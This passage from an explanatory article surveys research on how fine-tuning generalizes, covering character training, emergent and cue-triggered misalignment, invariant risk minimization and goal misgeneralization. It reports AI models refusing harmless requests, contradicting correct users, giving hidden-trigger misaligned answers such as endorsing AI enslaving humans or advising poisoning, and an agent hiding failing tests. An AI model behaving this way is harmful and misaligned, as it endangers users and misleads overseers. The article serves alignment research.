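|---|---|---|---|
| Preference stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
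| Preference stage and self-reflection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The varied-prompt stage alone produced personas that usually survived a turn of ordinary assistant text, and training on the models' writing about themselves made those personas considerably sturdier. This fits the character view, because a biography is direct evidence about who the Assistant is. But the improvement may simply come from more training, since the team did not test an equal amount of additional ordinary data.

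### Manner or choices

A recognizable persona isn't necessarily a disposition. The classifier learned to tell 11 sets of responses apart, and the easiest way to recognize a poetic or sarcastic assistant is by its prose. A score of 0.95 could therefore mean only that a surface style persisted. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that character training "changes **manner** over **content**". When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama and five of its trained versions all declined to help, each in its own style.

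The trait rankings come closer to measuring choices, but many of the choices were between ways of talking, such as formal and colloquial. GLM 4.5 Air also judged that test and taught all three models, so they may have converged partly because they learned the habits of a shared teacher. The paper acknowledges that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

Better evidence of a change in choices comes from tests the team ran to check that training had not damaged the models' abilities. One of them, ARC Challenge, consists of multiple-choice science questions. The model writes no text, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability, so tone can't affect the score.

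| Model | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2% | 56.0% | 58.4% | 41.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.0% | 61.3% | 60.5% | 52.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.0% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 49.3% |

The misaligned versions lost between 6 and 17 percentage points. The other two personas went through the same procedure and lost little or nothing, so general damage from training probably doesn't explain the drop. The misaligned persona's constitution calls for plausible answers that mislead, and its training data include many subtly wrong answers to LIMA's questions. The models apparently carried this behavior over from written advice to a format with no room for advice. This transfer goes beyond style, but it is modest because the models had practiced giving wrong answers.

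All of these models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger ones might generalize differently. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that character training can make Qwen and Gemma models of 9 to 31 billion parameters risk-averse in settings outside the training distribution. Risk aversion is a useful trait to test because it concerns which option a model chooses, regardless of its tone. The token budget mattered far more than any other aspect of training that the study varied. The study does not establish how coherent the resulting preferences are, and even its largest models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

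Traits trained in one subject can also spread to others. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on a character's answers in one domain and tested in others, including health, careers and car maintenance. Models trained to be sycophantic were also deferential in the new domains, and models trained to fabricate still did so confidently. Malice carried over more weakly.

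### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, found the best-known case of narrow training with broad effects by accident, while studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data mentioned the flaws. When they asked the trained model to rate its alignment with human values, it gave itself 40 out of 100, so they asked it about other things. It suggested that AI should enslave humans and advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

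The team called this *emergent misalignment* and published the study in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. On a larger set of questions, the rate was 5.9%.

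*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that help explain the effect. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned in the original tests.

The second control is hard to reconcile with the idea that models learn only how to write. The responses, and therefore their style, were identical in both cases, but the models generalized differently. The Bayesian account explains the difference easily. A decent programmer would gladly supply flawed code to a teacher who asked for it, so doing that is no evidence of malice. Slipping a flaw into a stranger's code is strong evidence of malice, because a decent programmer would hardly ever do it. Marks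 and colleagues point out that developers can exploit this by adding a prompt during training that asks for the bad behavior, a technique called inoculation prompting.

#### More domains and a "toxic persona"

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using bad advice in eight other domains, including health, law, car maintenance and math. For each domain they generated 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Wrong answers in every domain produced broad misalignment, and correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones.

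Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewarded bad answers without supplying any. The model therefore had no example responses whose style it could copy. They suggest that such misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model already has a representation of it.

To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. They narrowed 2.1 million features to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. In pretraining text, the most powerful of these is active mainly on the speech of morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. Their explanation closely matches that of Marks and colleagues. Amplifying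 a bad character makes the bad training answers more probable, and it also brings out the rest of that character's behavior.

The details don't fit neatly with a single villainous persona. Several of the ten features relate to sarcasm, and different datasets led to different patterns of bad behavior. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers, while those trained on subtly wrong advice recommended fewer illegal acts. If the 6,000 examples did install a character, it was not deeply rooted, because the change was easy to undo. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment in the insecure-code model to 0.1%, and the same number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

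#### What narrow data imply about varied prompts

The prompts in each of these datasets came from one domain, so transfer does not require varied prompts. The effect has also been easy to reproduce. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% for models trained on medical data, 34.5% for financial data and 27.3% for sports data, on 168 prompts outside the training domain.

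In the Bayesian account, a response instills a character more strongly the better it distinguishes that character from others. Code with undisclosed security flaws is strong evidence of character because few characters except saboteurs and incompetents would write it, whereas polite, sensible answers are weak evidence because nearly every helpful character would give them. A developer who wants to instill a good trait may therefore gain more from adding situations in which decent and merely agreeable characters would act differently than from adding another thousand topics. Emergent misalignment experiments can't test this directly, because GPT-4o already gave almost no misaligned answers, so training on good code had almost nothing to improve.

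The narrow data also didn't produce the same behavior everywhere. Four out of five answers to the selected questions were not misaligned, and the model refused to give a recipe for napalm. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that such models are "not coherent". Still, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 0% to 20%, which is a real change in the general level. The size of the change varied by model and prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed less misalignment than GPT-4o, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed none unless the researchers asked it for code. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that rates outside the training domain tend to rise with rates inside it, and Dubiński and colleagues found models that seemed aligned until a prompt resembled their training data.

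## The case from invariance theory that behavior holds only across what training varied

Models that seem aligned until a prompt resembles their training data are hard to explain under the character view, because a malicious character should be malicious in other settings too. Under the invariance view, behavior should depend on such conditions. This view draws on a branch of machine learning that studies why a model that works well in one setting fails in another.

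*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem using a network trained to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network learns to call green landscapes cows and beige landscapes camels. It then fails on cows at the beach. Grass is an incidental cue, meaning that it predicts the answer in the training data but has no bearing on whether an animal is a cow.

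The proposed remedy is to train a model on photographs from several sources and have it rely on the relationships that stay the same across them. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, and it could vanish in a third country. The model should therefore recognize cows by their shape, which is the same in both countries.

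### Environments and average loss

In this theory, each source of data is an environment e with its own distribution of inputs and correct outputs. The risk R^e(f) is the average loss of a predictor f in environment e. Nobody knows where the predictor will end up, so the aim is a low loss in the worst of all possible environments, including those that never appear in training:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

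Plain training, which researchers call empirical risk minimization, has a different target. It merges the n examples from all the training environments and minimizes their average loss:

$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling merged data, a routine step in training, discards the record of which environment each example came from. That record could be used to separate stable relationships from incidental ones.

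### Two environments and a misleading color

The same team built a small experiment from a well-known set of handwritten digits. The task is to decide whether a digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They reversed a random quarter of the labels, so a digit's shape predicts its label 75% of the time in every environment. Then they colored each digit red or green. Color matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

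If the two training environments are the same size, color matches 85% of the merged labels. Color is right and shape wrong in 0.25 × 0.85, or about 21%, of all examples, while shape is right and color wrong in 0.75 × 0.15, or about 11%. Color is therefore more likely to be right when the two disagree, so a predictor that uses both gives the same answers as one that uses only color.

| What the predictor uses | 90% environment | 80% environment | Test | Average training loss |
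|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
| Color | 90% | 80% | 10% | 0.42 |
| Both, weighted to minimize the average loss | 90% | 80% | 10% | 0.35 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gives to the correct label. Plain training leads to the predictor in the bottom row, which has the lowest training loss but is wrong nine times out of ten in the test. A real network did nearly as badly, scoring 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. A network that saw only gray digits scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test.

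### Invariant risk minimization

To find the stable relationship without being told what it is, Arjovsky and colleagues split the predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into an answer. Invariant risk minimization then looks for

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

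where the sum runs over the training environments. The constraint demands a single classifier that is the best possible one in each of them. A representation that keeps only color can't satisfy it, because the best classifier would have 90% confidence in color in one environment and 80% in the other. A representation that keeps only shape satisfies it, since 75% is the right confidence in both.

Each constraint contains an optimization problem of its own, which makes the whole problem very hard to solve. The practical version replaces the constraints with a penalty:

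$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

Here Φ produces the answer itself, and w is fixed at 1 and multiplies its output. The gradient measures how much the loss in one environment would change if the predictor became slightly more or less confident. It is zero in every environment if the predictor's confidence suits them all. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

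For the predictor in the bottom row of the table, the gradient is −0.058 in the 90% environment, where more confidence would help, and +0.058 in the 80% environment, where less would. Plain training adds the two gradients, which cancel. The penalty adds their squares, which gives 0.0067. The shape predictor has zero penalty but a higher loss summed over both environments (1.125 compared with 0.709), so its total is lower only once λ exceeds about 62.

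In the experiment, a network trained this way scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. Compared with plain training, its score was about 17 points lower in training and about 50 points higher in the test.

### What varied prompts do without a penalty

Supervised fine-tuning is plain training, since its loss sums the losses on all the responses and has no term that compares one kind of prompt with another. Developers also usually shuffle prompts about poems, Python and sourdough together. Varied prompts can therefore help only by weakening correlations in the merged data.

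That may be enough. Suppose the digit test had a third training environment of the same size, in which color matched the label 20% of the time. Color would then match only 63% of the merged labels. Shape would be the better predictor when the two disagreed, so plain training would score 75% everywhere without any penalty. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates the opposite change, strengthening the training link between color and label from 50% to 98%. As the link strengthened, plain training's accuracy on the training data climbed toward 99%, while its accuracy on a test with the link reversed fell to 14%. A predictor limited to shape stayed near 85% throughout.

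The same arithmetic applies to formal language, which Murray and colleagues suggested a model might come to treat as a request for code. Formal requests for recipes and casual requests for code would both weaken that link. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) use the term "feature removal" for a similar technique, in which developers train image models on randomly cropped, flipped or recolored copies. The more someone alters a feature without changing the label, the less the model's answers depend on that feature. They add that this improves performance in other domains only if the chosen alterations happen to cancel the misleading cues. Varying prompt topics similarly removes topic as a condition for the behavior, but it doesn't remove features that stayed the same across topics.

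Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, found an exception to the rule that training without a penalty absorbs incidental cues. Their model estimates a matrix from linear measurements, a much simpler problem than language modeling. Each environment's data combine the same stable signal with a spurious signal that varies between environments. If each training batch mixes the environments, the model learns the stable signal plus the average of the spurious ones. If each batch comes from a single environment and the training steps are large, the updates push the spurious part in different directions and it never builds up. The proof requires the spurious signals to vary a lot compared with their average. It doesn't extend to language models, but it raises the possibility that the order of fine-tuning data matters as well as its variety.

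### When every response shows the trait

Colored digits have two labels, and the model has to work out which one applies. If candor is treated as the label, the four miniature examples all have the same one, because every response is candid, whether the question is about code or bread. No feature of a prompt predicts whether the response will be candid, so the model gains nothing by using one as a shortcut. The same holds for any trait that is uniform across a dataset.

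This is an advantage of the recipe. It also comes close to a case in which Arjovsky and colleagues expect plain training to work, where one rule is right in every environment. They warn that finding the rule would still take data from many environments. The advantage covers only the features of the responses that are uniform. In LIMA, length is not uniform, because it correlates with the "how to" titles.

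The difficulty lies with features that every prompt shares. All four examples are single-turn chats in English, and none involves software tools. Let c(x) be 1 for prompts of that kind and 0 for all others, and compare two models:

$$f_{\text{always}}(x) = \text{candid}, \qquad f_{\text{chat}}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{candid} & \text{if } c(x) = 1 \\ \text{as before fine-tuning} & \text{if } c(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

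Every training prompt has c(x) = 1, so the two models give identical responses to all of them. Their average losses are the same, and so are their losses in each environment:

$$R^e(f_{\text{always}}) = R^e(f_{\text{chat}}) \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

The gradients match as well, so the invariance penalty can't distinguish the two models, however large λ is. Adding another million chats on new topics wouldn't change this. In the digit test, color predicted the wrong label in 10% to 20% of the training examples, which counted against using it, but the chat format has no such exceptions. A single agentic task with a candid response would give f_always the lower loss, provided the model was less than fully candid in such tasks before.

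This is the central argument for the invariance view, and it would explain the gap that Anthropic found between chat and agentic tasks, but it doesn't fully prove that view. Arjovsky and colleagues define invariance only over inputs that the training environments share. Outside the inputs that training covered, they see "no reason to believe that our predictor will generalize" if there is no prior knowledge to go on. The data don't settle whether candor will persist or disappear without the chat format.

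Something other than the fine-tuning data must then decide between f_always and f_chat. Simplicity may favor f_always, because a model that is always candid doesn't have to detect whether it is in a chat. *Where is the Mind?* makes this point about constant vectors. But simplicity can also favor the wrong rule, as it did with the green landscapes. Pretraining, which the character view relies on, may also decide between them. The character view can therefore be right about a setting that the fine-tuning data don't cover, and the two views conflict only if the invariance view predicts that the behavior will fail there.

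### How many environments it takes

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear relationships. If the training environments are numerous and different enough, a relationship that is stable across them is stable in every other environment that the theory allows. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments that takes in a simple model of classification. The label y is +1 or −1, and each input combines stable features z_c with incidental features z_e:

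$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The averages μ_c are the same in every environment, while the averages μ_e of the d_e incidental features change. Even with unlimited data, the method is guaranteed to find the right predictor only if there are more than d_e training environments. With d_e or fewer, a predictor that still uses incidental features scores best, and in some cases one that uses only incidental features can outscore the right one.

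An example with two cues shows why. Suppose long prompts strongly predict the label in one environment and weakly in another, and formal wording does the reverse. A score that adds length and formality together could be equally reliable in both environments, so it would look like a stable relationship. Exposing it would require a third environment where its reliability differed. Real prompts vary in length, formality, spelling, topic, layout and many other ways, so a developer is unlikely to have more distinct kinds of prompt than incidental features.

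The results are worse for nonlinear models, which include all neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only stable features where nearly all the training data lie, and every feature elsewhere. It gives the ideal answers on all but a tiny fraction of the training data and incurs almost no penalty. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like a predictor produced by plain training on nearly every input, and if the incidental cues predict the wrong answers there, almost all its answers are wrong. This predictor has the same structure as f_chat, with one rule for familiar inputs and another for everything else. Ruling it out would require training environments that cover nearly all possible ones, and plain training should then do just as well. The proof shows that such a predictor can satisfy the method, but not that training would tend to produce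 it.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that the practical version of invariant risk minimization, which uses a gradient penalty, can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems and do worse than plain training.

### Tests against plain training

In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had helped write the original paper on invariant risk minimization, compared it and seven other specialized methods with plain training. They used seven sets of images, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects, and trained 45,900 networks, holding out one environment at a time for testing. When they tuned each method on data set aside from the training environments, plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy, invariant risk minimization 66.0%, and the best method 67.2%. None of the three ways of tuning they tried gave any method an advantage of more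 than a point over plain training.

The seven datasets included the colored digits, where the method's earlier success depended on how its settings were chosen. When they were chosen using data like the training data, the method scored 51.8% and plain training scored 52.0%. When they were chosen using the test environment, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. A network that ignores color does worse on any data where color predicts the label well, so a developer without test data would probably reject the settings that produce such a network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that every method assumes some invariance across environments and that nobody can test this assumption in advance.

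A later test on text is more favorable to invariant risk minimization. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, created misleading cues in three ways in each of three datasets (book reviews, news articles and film plots). In one case, they inserted words that matched a film's genre 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. A model trained in the ordinary way classified 14.7% of the test plots correctly, compared with 72.8% for one trained with invariant risk minimization. Across all nine combinations of dataset and cue, invariant risk minimization was more accurate on the test by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but less accurate by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data.

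The method also worked on a naturally occurring cue. In short biographies, gender predicts profession, and the researchers resampled the biographies so that this link held for 99% of people in one training environment, 80% in the other and nobody in the test. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% to 79%. The method helped less when the cue was an actor's name added to a film review, perhaps because the model had already learned associations with the names. Morgan Freeman's name usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. A strong penalty raised accuracy from 57% to 67% on reviews with the misleading name, but lowered it from 76% to 72% on reviews with no added name.

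These results concern a small, frozen language model with one trainable layer on top. This keeps the comparison fair, but it also avoids the nonlinear case in which Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the method to fail. Grunenwald and colleagues also built their environments so that a known cue would vary, whereas the photographs and sketches in the other study differ in many ways at once. When Grunenwald and colleagues made the cue's strength more similar across environments, the method's advantage tended to shrink, and with no difference the method reduced to plain training. Features that every fine-tuning prompt shares also have no difference for the method to use. Adding an invariance penalty to fine-tuning might therefore help with cues that vary, but it could not make up for a setting the data leave out.

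### A coin that never moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provides a clear experimental example of varied training data with one fixed feature. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got a reward only for reaching the coin. A program generated 100,000 training levels with different layouts but always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

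The team then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, just as f_always and f_chat have the same loss on every chat. The varied levels made the agent good at running and jumping but did not separate the two goals, and Langosco and colleagues write that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

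Further tests showed that "go right" was only part of what the agent had learned. When the team made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference to those values. Two parts of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the same goal. The coin still had some effect on the agent's behavior, because the agent missed it somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

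The experiment also shows that competence can carry over to a new setting when the goal does not. A language model working as an agent could similarly write fluent, well-organized reports but no longer mention the failing tests, and a reader who judged only the writing would not notice.

When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, repeated the experiment but placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level. That was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level, although none had appeared in the other 80% during training.

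This last result counts against a strict reading of the invariance view. The coin's position varied only over a narrow range, yet the behavior held far outside it. Once position was no longer a perfect guide to the coin, the agent apparently learned to look for the coin itself. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a similar result for two models that answer questions about images. Fine-tuning them on more kinds of misleading cues improved their accuracy on kinds absent from training, but lowered it on ordinary questions.

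Varied training helped less in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. How far a behavior spreads beyond the range varied in training evidently depends on the task, and the theory gives no general rule for predicting it.

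### What decides the open cases

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Training had not settled whether the goal was the color or the shape. The agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time, far more often than chance.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices. They trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a black ring. Some agents had one goal, and others had a second goal after the first. The researchers then offered every agent all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object it reached first. Training had not prepared the agents for these choices, but their preferences were fairly consistent. A single score fitted to each object correctly predicted an agent's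 more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting.

Shape usually mattered more than color in these mazes, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem. The training goals allowed either preference in each study, so they can't explain the difference, which probably comes from the agents' networks and the look of the objects. Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal had none of those features.

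Brown and Young could predict much of this from an agent's training history. Their model assigns each color and shape a value that it updates during training, and some features gain value faster than others. The model uses 57 adjustable parameters for a larger set of 298 agents. After fitting it to agents with one stage of training, they could predict the preferences of agents with two.

If language models behave similarly, what an assistant does outside chat depends on which features of its examples are most salient to the model and on what it learned in pretraining. That behavior could be regular, and even predictable, without being what the developer intended. The maze experiments can't show which features those would be. They used one type of network and one training run per agent, and the goals were objects with only a color and a shape.

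## Whether models trained on varied prompts still rely on incidental cues

A developer who trains a model on hundreds of thousands of varied prompts might expect incidental cues to cancel out. The character view supports that expectation, because a candid person is candid whether a question is formal or casual. The invariance view predicts that the model will keep using any cue that consistently accompanied a behavior in training, however large the dataset. The style view is compatible with either result, because cues can affect the format of a model's responses as easily as its choices.

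### Faults in commercial assistants

Training data for assistants usually combines many smaller datasets, each with its own purpose, such as teaching the model to write code or refuse harmful requests. Murray and colleagues call these datasets chunks. The prompts in a chunk often share features that nobody chose, and a model can learn to respond to those features.

The examples come from models current in late 2025. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no and then gave 5+8=13 as the right sum, so it could evidently do the arithmetic. In 20 runs of each wording, it always answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Claude Opus 4.5 responded to a message from a parent who had accidentally locked a child in a room as if it were a riddle, and answered that the boy was a donkey.

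To find such faults systematically, the team built a search tool called SURF. It starts with a description of a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a long list of possible prompt attributes, such as being in Russian or asking about cars. Each round has three steps:

1. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes.
2. The assistant under test answers them, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the fault.
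3. The tool keeps the highest-scoring prompts and favors their attributes in the next round.

The weight of an attribute a in the next round is the total score of the kept prompts that have it:

$$w(a) = \sum_{j} s_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

Here s_j is the score of prompt j, and A_j is its set of attributes. The table gives the share of each search's 75 final results that actually showed the fault.

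| Fault | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Analysis that ignores the user's distress or other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Needless math | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |
| Contradicting a user who is right | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
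| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |

These rates don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because the tool searched specifically for prompts that cause failures. A score of 100% means only that the search found enough of these prompts to fill its list, and a low score may mean that the search missed them. When the team rewrote each of the top prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to every version, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than for the original wording. The triggers were therefore usually broader than a particular phrase. Outsiders can't identify them, because the developers of the commercial models have not released their training data.

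### Tracing faults to the data

Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, has public training data. The data includes about 940,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, so it is varied. A tool called TURF lists ten attributes of every training prompt and ten of every response. Given a faulty answer, it finds the 1,000 response attributes that best match the fault, then counts which kinds of prompt they came with. When the fault was needless code, 831 of the 1,000 came with prompts in formal, elaborate language.

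| Cue in the prompt | What Tülu 3 tends to do | Pattern in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborate words such as "elucidate" | Writes code nobody asked for | "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset |
| LaTeX, a notation for formulas | Writes code for an algebra program it cannot run and invents the output | LaTeX is in 23% of the prompts in one math dataset and 0.07% of those in the others; 65% of that dataset's responses use the program |
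| A question about who made an AI model | Sometimes names the Allen Institute, whatever the model | 220 prompts teach Tülu 3 who made it |
| "When did X invent Y?" | Denies that X invented Y | About 250 responses reject false inventions |
| A math problem in two numbered parts | Ends with "I hope it is correct" | The phrase follows 93% of such problems |

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found the habit in the last row independently, by a different method.

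Some of these cues affect how well the model performs. Murray and colleagues restyled 1,500 logic questions to look like the data-extraction tasks in Tülu 3's training set, with headings such as "Context:". The content stayed the same and the prompts included no instruction to answer briefly, but Tülu 3 wrote 70% fewer tokens, often just one word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. It could still reason through the questions, but was less likely to do so in this format. Qwen2 7B, the comparison model, hardly changed.

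The invention questions are the best evidence that the training data caused a fault. They belong to a set of about 11,000 prompts used to train the model to push back against users and be less sycophantic. In one, the user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response is that he didn't. After training, Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The team then trained new models with different numbers of these rejections and of correct answers about real inventions. With fewer rejections or more correct answers, the models were less likely to deny true claims, and every version still rejected more than 90% of false ones. Removing the rest of the 11,000 prompts also reduced the wrong denials, so the fault apparently came from a general readiness to contradict users as well as a narrow rule of rejecting invention questions.

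Those 250 rejections are all consistent with the disposition the developers wanted, which is to correct false premises, but they are equally consistent with denying any claim in that form. Only an example of a true invention can distinguish the two. A larger model doesn't remove the ambiguity. Tülu 3's versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters were trained on the same supervised data, and all of them learned such cues, although the smallest did so most consistently.

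Putting almost any earlier exchange before the question made the denial of true inventions less common, even when that exchange contained more rejections. The training examples had no earlier conversation, so the habit seems to have depended on the question coming first as well as on its form.

### Sentence structure as a cue

Incidental cues can be as subtle as a sentence's grammatical pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use this pattern to guess a sentence's topic. They fine-tuned Olmo 2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples of facts and gave each type of fact its own sequence of parts of speech. A fact about a country might say that Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" France. When the team rewrote the same facts in another topic's pattern, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy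 fell from 0.94 to 0.40, and the two smaller models lost nearly as much. When the team kept the familiar pattern but changed the meaning with antonyms, the models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time.

Pattern and topic matched perfectly in this dataset, so the experiment shows what models can learn but not what they usually do. Shaib and colleagues also tested real training data. For a tweet sentiment task, they sorted the prompt patterns by whether a model had answered correctly, then replaced some words with synonyms. Olmo 2 7B scored 0.85 on the patterns it had answered correctly before and 0.48 on the others. Part of that gap comes from the sorting, because a model that fails a prompt tends to fail a slight rewording of it too. GPT-4o had a similar gap and Llama 4 Maverick had none, but the researchers could not confirm that either model had trained on this data.

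The results for refusals are more worrying. Olmo 2 7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. It refused only 2.5% when each request followed an instruction typical of step-by-step reasoning exercises, a part of the training data with no refusals. An instruction typical of math exercises raised refusals to 48%, so unfamiliar wording alone can't explain the drop.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

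A model that denies Franklin invented the lightning rod is mostly a nuisance. Dubiński and colleagues studied cues that control behavior closer to a model's values. They asked whether harmless data removes emergent misalignment.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes. A fifth of these were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when users said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they said they were bored on a fishing trip. Other experiments combined insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. The coding cue in the table is a system prompt that tells the model to write its answer as a Python string, whatever the question.

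| Training data | Model | Cue | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | GPT-4o | A sea theme | 0% | Up to 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4o | Coding | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4.1 | Coding | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Coding | Near 0% | 0.41% |
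| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Preparing a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Even when 90% of its training data was insecure code, GPT-4o looked aligned unless the prompt requested a Python string. With that cue, it gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on subjects unrelated to programming. The character view explains this breadth well, because such behaviors go together in a malicious character. It doesn't explain why requesting a Python string would bring out that character, but the invariance view does, because format reliably separated the insecure code from the chats in the training mix.

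Training on harmless chats afterwards worked much better than mixing them in. With the cue, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned. That is about ten times the rate without the cue, but it is small, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight test questions.

The last row weakens one argument for the character view, that models stay aligned if users had an innocent reason to request the insecure code. GPT-4.1 became misaligned when test prompts were framed as teaching, like the training prompts, even though the training prompts had worded that purpose in many different ways. GPT-4o's misalignment rate was only 0.3%, so the innocent explanation may have worked better for GPT-4o than for GPT-4.1.

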